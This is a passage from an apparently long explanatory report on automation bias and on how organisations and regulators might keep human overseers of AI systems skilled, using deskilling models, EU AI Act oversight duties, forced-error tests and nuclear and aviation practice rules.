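| Student's d′ alone | System's d′ alone | Ideal responsibility | Measured responsibility | d′ together |
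|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The ideal share of responsibility is what a person would have if they combined both sources of information as well as possible. Weaker students with the better system should have had only 12% of the responsibility, but they took 46%, and student and system together did worse than the system alone. Telling such people to use their own judgment more would have made the results even worse.

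A high ideal share isn't always good either, because it can mean that the system leaves most of the sorting to the person. When a system with the same d′ of 2.3 wrongly flags 65% of sound items to catch 99.6% of defects, the weaker student's ideal share rises from 12% to 73%. An employer who wants a person to contribute more would do better to improve that person's skill or provide information the system lacks.

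### The duty to give reasons

Suppose an AI handles grant applications so well that Dora's ideal responsibility is close to zero. Ms Reid can still ask Dora why the council refused the grant. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that "the system is usually right" is not an adequate answer. It is a reason to trust the system, but Dora must give reasons that concern Ms Reid's case.

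Jovchevski and colleagues are most worried about people who follow a machine's advice despite seeing evidence against it. For example, a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient who has smoked for years. She judges it suspicious, but discharges the patient because the system says it is benign. They argue that she isn't governing her own action, since she acts against her own conclusion. If her hospital also makes her justify every disagreement with the system but never an agreement, she may stop seeing herself as someone entitled to decide.

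Deferring to the AI can be good judgment. If the system is right in most cases where it and the radiologist disagree, her patients are safer when she follows it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably outperforms people at something they can't check, and that someone who is unsure of her own view and defers to a system she has good reason to trust may be acting autonomously. Their argument gives Dora a reason to be able to explain the AI's recommendation and recognise what would count against it, but it doesn't show that she should overrule the AI more often.

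The AI could probably explain the refusal too. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI that performs every task flawlessly once people have told it what to do. Yao argues that people would still have to decide what the grant is for, whether the rule is legitimate and how an applicant can challenge it. This is partly because Yao stipulates that the AI has no authority over such questions. The argument also supports keeping only some unaided abilities. Dora has to understand what the savings limit does to question whether it is fair, but she doesn't need to read bank statements quickly. Yao agrees that not everyone needs every skill, as long as Ms Reid can reach someone who understands the decision and has the authority to reopen it.

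### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Even an organisation that values human skill may let it run down when its tools improve. Li Gan and Eric Gan model this in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Their imaginary organisation uses people and an automated checker to find errors, and the evidence adds up as follows:

d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker

The 0.25 is what people could detect without special training. The checker contributes 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on its quality, and nothing when it fails. Skill fades by 15% per period, and the organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for. It foresees the fading and bears all the harm from missed errors, so carelessness plays no part in the result. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the model gives these detection rates after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails:

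| Checker | Routine practice kept | While working | At first failure | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker lets its staff's skill decline because skill adds so little to detection while the checker works. By the model's formula, if its staff were as skilled as those at the organisation with the weakest checker, ordinary detection would rise only from 99.3% to 99.9%, but detection when the checker first fails would rise from 21.5% to 75.0%.

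The organisation with the best checker still does better on average, missing 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. During failures, though, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the organisation wants the lowest average cost or a minimum standard that always holds. Guaranteeing at least 50% detection at all times would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and would not raise them for the other two.

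These results come from a model whose numbers Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from measurements of any workplace. In the model, the checker is down a fifth of the time in the long run. If it failed less often, the organisation would have even less reason to pay for practice. Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed and that people don't defer to it too much. Some real tools make human expertise more valuable, and the result can reverse for those tools.

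Staff can quickly catch more errors during a failure by accepting more false alarms. If they object to 20% of sound files instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of faulty files at the first failure instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill. Among 1,000 files of which 20 are faulty, they would catch about six more errors and raise 147 more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be tolerable for an afternoon if someone has time to deal with the objections.

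Gan and Gan also show why an organisation can't rely on retraining people after the checker fails. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, after three rounds of loss, they must start with

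1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

or 37% more skill than the job requires. With the detection formula above, a team that must never fall below 50% detection would have to start at about 60%. The reserve can be smaller if training is already under way, if help arrives sooner, or if working without the checker keeps people in practice.

### How much practice is enough?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulate what happens when an organisation requires people to do a fixed share of their work without AI. Ability, H, runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

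α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of work people hand to the AI, α is how fast they learn and β is how fast they forget. They learn only from work they do themselves, and learn slowly if they have little ability to build on. They also hand over more when the AI is better than they are or when their colleagues do so.

The researchers simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with an AI that had a capability of 0.9 on the same scale as human ability and failed 5% of the time. People's ability settled at 0.159 without required practice, 0.305 when they had to do 20% of their work without AI, and 0.528 when they had to do 40%.

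Park and colleagues emphasise that 20% practice preserves 92% more ability than none, but the resulting score of 0.305 is less than a third of full ability. Of the policies they tried, only 40% practice passed 0.5, which they treat as the threshold for resilience. They estimate that an AI-free day reduces that day's output by about 20%, or a five-day week's output by 4%. The estimate doesn't count extra mistakes, which were the main downside in the benefits office.

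The evidence behind the simulation is thin. In each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose a forgetting rate to match a single reported decline, including the disputed exam result from Bastani and colleagues and the contested fall in Polish colonoscopy. Because one adjustable number can always be set to match one result, these matches do little to support the model. The model also predicts that people who lose nearly all their ability will barely recover even without the AI, which fits poorly with evidence that people relearn lost skills quickly. Park and colleagues call their threshold for collapse a hypothesis. Their figures justify testing different amounts of practice, but not adopting 20% or 40% as a rule.

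### What to keep and what to let go

An organisation should decide ability by ability. It has good reason to keep one if a decision could fall due before the AI or other help is available, if people catch serious errors that the AI misses, or if someone affected by the decision may need a person to explain or reopen it. If none of these applies, it can usually let the ability go. For the pharmacists and caseworkers, the results might look like this:

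| Ability | If the AI is unavailable | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a dangerous drug in an urgent order | The patient can't wait | Keep it at working speed, in someone on every shift |
| Rebuilding the reasons for a grant refusal | An appeal can usually wait a few days | Keep it in a few people, and test it with a longer limit |
| Noticing that a calculated dose is far too high | The mistake could reach the patient | Keep it |
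| Working out the exact dose by hand | A calculator will do | Let it go |
| Polishing a letter's wording | A plainer letter will do | Let it go |

Before dropping a task, the organisation should check what people learn from it. Yao distinguishes a task that has become unnecessary from what people learned by doing it. The council may no longer need Dora to write refusal letters, but writing them may have been how she learned which facts decide a case. If so, the council can let the AI write the letters and have new caseworkers reconstruct the reasoning behind a few closed decisions each month.

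For the abilities it keeps, the organisation can use test results to decide how much staff should practise. It chooses the lowest detection rate it could accept during a failure, adds a reserve to cover the training delay, and tests staff on the kinds of cases a failure would bring. Staff practise more if they fall short of the target and can practise less if they are comfortably above it. The tests have to be large or infrequent, because Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too few to detect one period's loss of skill in their model.

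Yao suggests recording such decisions in a short statement. It would name the practice that is changing, who is responsible for it, the ability the old practice built, and who depends on that ability. It would also say how staff will keep using the ability and what result would trigger a review. For the pharmacists, the trigger could be a night shift on which nobody has passed the unaided test.

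## What do laws and regulators require, and could these tests become part of the rules?

A hospital that set such a trigger would go beyond what the EU's AI Act requires. The Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. It doesn't specify how overseers should keep up their skills, or how anyone should check that they can work without the AI. US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots are much more specific.

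### What the EU's AI Act requires

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards, or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

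The system must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still give in to it. For example, training in AI literacy didn't stop physicians from being misled by wrong recommendations.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them in it. Neither article places a duty on the overseers themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that the Act doesn't specify how people should maintain this competence when an AI does the routine work, or how to verify it for periods when the AI is unavailable.

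A court might decide that "necessary competence" includes being able to work without the AI. But a hospital could argue that a pharmacist who qualified fifteen years ago and took a half-day course on the software has all the competence she needs.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment delays the whole block of rules that contains Articles 14 and 26, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

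### Guidance and standards

The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but they only cover which systems count as high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reported that guidance on how to comply would follow. Under the draft, having a person in the process "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026), so a company can't avoid the rules just by having someone sign off each decision.

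The details may end up in a technical standard on human oversight, which the European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that some of these standards carry a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard has met the legal requirements it covers.

A draft appeared in August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to its page at DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The contents list there includes clauses on testing for automation bias, how quickly overseers must react, what to do when they are overloaded, and training material. No heading mentions keeping up skills or working without the AI, and a test for automation bias would not measure either.

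Spain's AI supervisory agency has gone further in non-binding guidance. AESIA (2025) suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer would use it before the system goes live and again in training, to see whether people catch the mistakes. In one example, which is very close to Dora's job, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot this, mark it as wrong and give the correct range.

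These are effectively seeded errors, although AESIA doesn't call them that. AESIA would allow them only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could harm someone. This limit is sensible, but it makes the exercise more like a prompted search than ordinary work. The AI also stays on throughout, but a deployer could fairly easily add an unaided test by giving staff a matched set of cases with the AI switched off.

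Regulators could require unaided tests without amending the Act. If a provider listed such a test in its instructions as a measure for deployers, Article 26 would oblige deployers to follow it. The German technology association VDE wrote in February 2026 that the planned standard would give guidance on stating competency requirements in the instructions. Providers have little commercial reason to include a test voluntarily, since few customers want software that requires one. National regulators of medicine, pharmacy or law may be more willing to require tests, and Article 26 leaves deployers' other legal duties in place.

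### Meaningful human involvement

In the UK and California, whether certain rules on automated decisions apply can depend on a person's involvement. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. People affected by a significant decision of that kind have extra protections, including the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" by what the person involved in the decision understood.

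California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, come closer to defining it that way. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

Both approaches give organisations a reason to overstate what their reviewers do, because organisations are free of some obligations if the reviewers' involvement counts as meaningful. Test results could help a regulator check such claims. Dora's answers about what would change Ms Reid's refusal were no better than guesses, so a regulator could reasonably doubt that Dora knew how to use the AI's output. To check whether she had also analysed the file on the day, the regulator would need logs showing which documents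 she opened and for how long.

### Jobs that already require practice

US regulations require reactor operators to stay in practice. Under the nuclear licensing rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming, including a full plant tour and all required shift handovers.

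Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written exam as part of a retraining programme, which lasts up to two years and then repeats. The rules list 27 exercises for the programme, from starting up the reactor to dealing with a broken steam line. Operators practise twelve of them every year, including large power changes under manual control and a loss of electrical power. The exercise most like an AI failure deals with a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators practise it every two years. Plants can replace the standard list with their own training programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it.

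Airline pilots have a simpler minimum. To serve on an airline crew, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires a pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. These can be done in an approved simulator.

This rule doesn't count how much of a flight she flies by hand. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the Federal Aviation Administration noticed an increase in manual handling errors and in 2013 encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who use automation stay proficient at flying manually. The agency was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually, and so whether airlines were following its advice.

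A minimum number of hours on the job wouldn't work as a rule for AI users. A pharmacist who works full time beside an AI would easily meet the reactor operators' minimum for shifts, yet she might not have checked an order alone for a year. A better rule would set a minimum number of orders for her to check each quarter without the AI, using closed or simulated cases. Meeting that minimum would still only show that she had practised. Because practice doesn't guarantee skill, reactor operators also have to take a test.

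### What results would have to show

An inspector could check human oversight with a checklist covering, for example, whether staff have been told about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts this with a test in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and are scored on how many of its errors they catch and correct. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can satisfy one even if its staff catch no errors. Tests measure whether oversight works, but they need people trained in experimental methods, the results may not transfer to other workplaces, and nobody knows how often to repeat them.

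Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test if the results aren't clear. But a bad arrangement can meet every item on the checklist without triggering a test, so inspectors should also test a random sample of the organisations that pass.

Regulators need different test results for different decisions. Before approving a system, a regulator would want to know how many of the AI's mistakes the staff catch while using it, and how well they work without it. These results can't show what a year of use will do to people's skills, because nobody has used the system that long. The regulator could give temporary approval and require another unaided test after twelve months. If some hospitals get the AI later than others, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group.

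*When buying a system*, an organisation can use the contract to require the supplier to provide a forced-error mode, a way to switch the AI off for tests, and logs that the buyer can read. To choose between two products by their effect on staff skill, it would need to randomly assign staff to one or the other and later test everyone without either. Suppliers' figures for accuracy with AI assistance can't replace this comparison. The trial would need large groups, so a small council would have to run it jointly with others.

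*Periodic requalification* demands the most of the test, since someone's job may depend on one score. Suppose a pharmacist has to catch 32 of 40 planted errors (80%) to pass. If she normally catches 75% of such errors, she has a 30% chance of passing, or 51% if she is allowed one retake. A colleague who normally catches 85% has a 13.5% chance of failing. A longer test would reduce both kinds of mistake, and a borderline score should lead to more testing before anyone misses work. The regulator would also need evidence that people who pass do better at work, and that skill doesn't fade much between tests. If the disputed fall in detection rates in Polish colonoscopy was a loss of skill, it happened within about three months, and a yearly test would come too late.

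*A limit on caseload* requires evidence that people miss more errors as the load rises. In a simulated shift, a hospital could randomly assign pharmacists to check 20, 25 or 30 orders an hour with the AI on. If they caught 80%, 78% and 60% of the AI's errors, a limit of 25 would make sense. If they caught 60% at every speed, a limit would achieve nothing, and the hospital should look at training or how the software presents its recommendations. The hospital should also repeat the exercise with the AI off, because pharmacists can probably check fewer orders safely during an outage.

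*After an incident*, investigators usually want to know whether the person who missed the error, say a pharmacist, should have caught it. They could give the same file to twenty of her colleagues, mixed in with ordinary files, with the same time limit and AI recommendation. This would be more useful than testing her weeks later, which won't settle the question because she will be more alert than she was that night. If twelve colleagues also miss the error, the true share who would miss it is probably between 36% and 81%, and disciplining one pharmacist is unlikely to prevent the next incident. If only one colleague misses it, the investigators have more reason to look at what was different about the pharmacist or her shift.

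### The case against compulsory tests

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that policies should rely so heavily on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are unable to do what such policies expect of them. In his view, requiring oversight makes matters worse because it makes faulty algorithms seem safe and lets governments and suppliers escape responsibility for the harm those algorithms do.

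Much of the evidence on automation bias supports Green's doubts about people's abilities. Green also proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification and the evidence. Langer and colleagues cite Green when they describe testing oversight empirically. An unaided test could supply part of the evidence Green would require.

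Compulsory testing addresses Green's objection only if bad results can stop the system from being used. If staff who fail only have to retrain and try again, the organisation will keep the AI whatever the scores, and the tests will become another source of false reassurance. Good results wouldn't be enough either, because the grant rules built into the system could be unfair even if Dora's whole office passed.

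A rule would also have to cover failures that nobody notices. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight of automated decisions, lists as a flawed assumption that systems will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. The rule would therefore have to require a test in which people are shown AI output that contains errors, as well as an unaided test.

Another worry is that staff will learn to pass the test without getting better at the job. This is harmless if the test closely matches the job, since an operator who practises handling a loss of coolant for the exam is also preparing for a real one. It becomes a problem if the errors are predictable. Pharmacists who learn that the planted mistakes always involve allergies or doubled doses will look for those and skim the rest. Testers can check for this by adding a few kinds of error that have never appeared before. If people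 catch 85% of the familiar kinds but only 50% of new ones that were equally hard in a pilot, much of their score comes from knowing the test. The nuclear rules add another safeguard by letting the regulator ask for copies of a plant's exams or give the exams itself, though plants usually run their own.

The tests would add to people's work, but needn't add much. Two 80-order tests a year would take about 0.4% of the working hours of a pharmacist who works 1,700 hours a year. Writing and marking the tests would cost more, and small organisations would find this hardest to afford because they need as many good test cases as large ones. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about how to comply may already discourage small firms from using AI. Sharing banks of test cases would help, as would limiting compulsory tests to abilities that people need at short notice. Employers should also provide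 paid time for the tests and for practice, so that people don't have to use their evenings.

The hardest problem to design around is that a certificate could shift more blame onto users. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it now falls on users. If a pharmacist passes the test in March and misses an error in June, her employer can say that she had been shown to be competent and must have been careless. Without the test, the employer might have had to explain the software and the staffing.

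The nuclear rules address part of this by giving duties to the plant as well as the operator. The plant must run the retraining programme, use the exams to find where people are weak, offer faster retraining to those who need it, and record the extra training it gives. An AI rule could likewise make the deployer responsible for having enough people on each shift who have passed, and treat a low average score as a fault in the deployer's arrangements.

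Investigators would also need to compare the test conditions with those of the shift. If the pharmacist passed with two and a half minutes per order but had forty seconds per order on the night of the error, the hospital would have to explain the difference.
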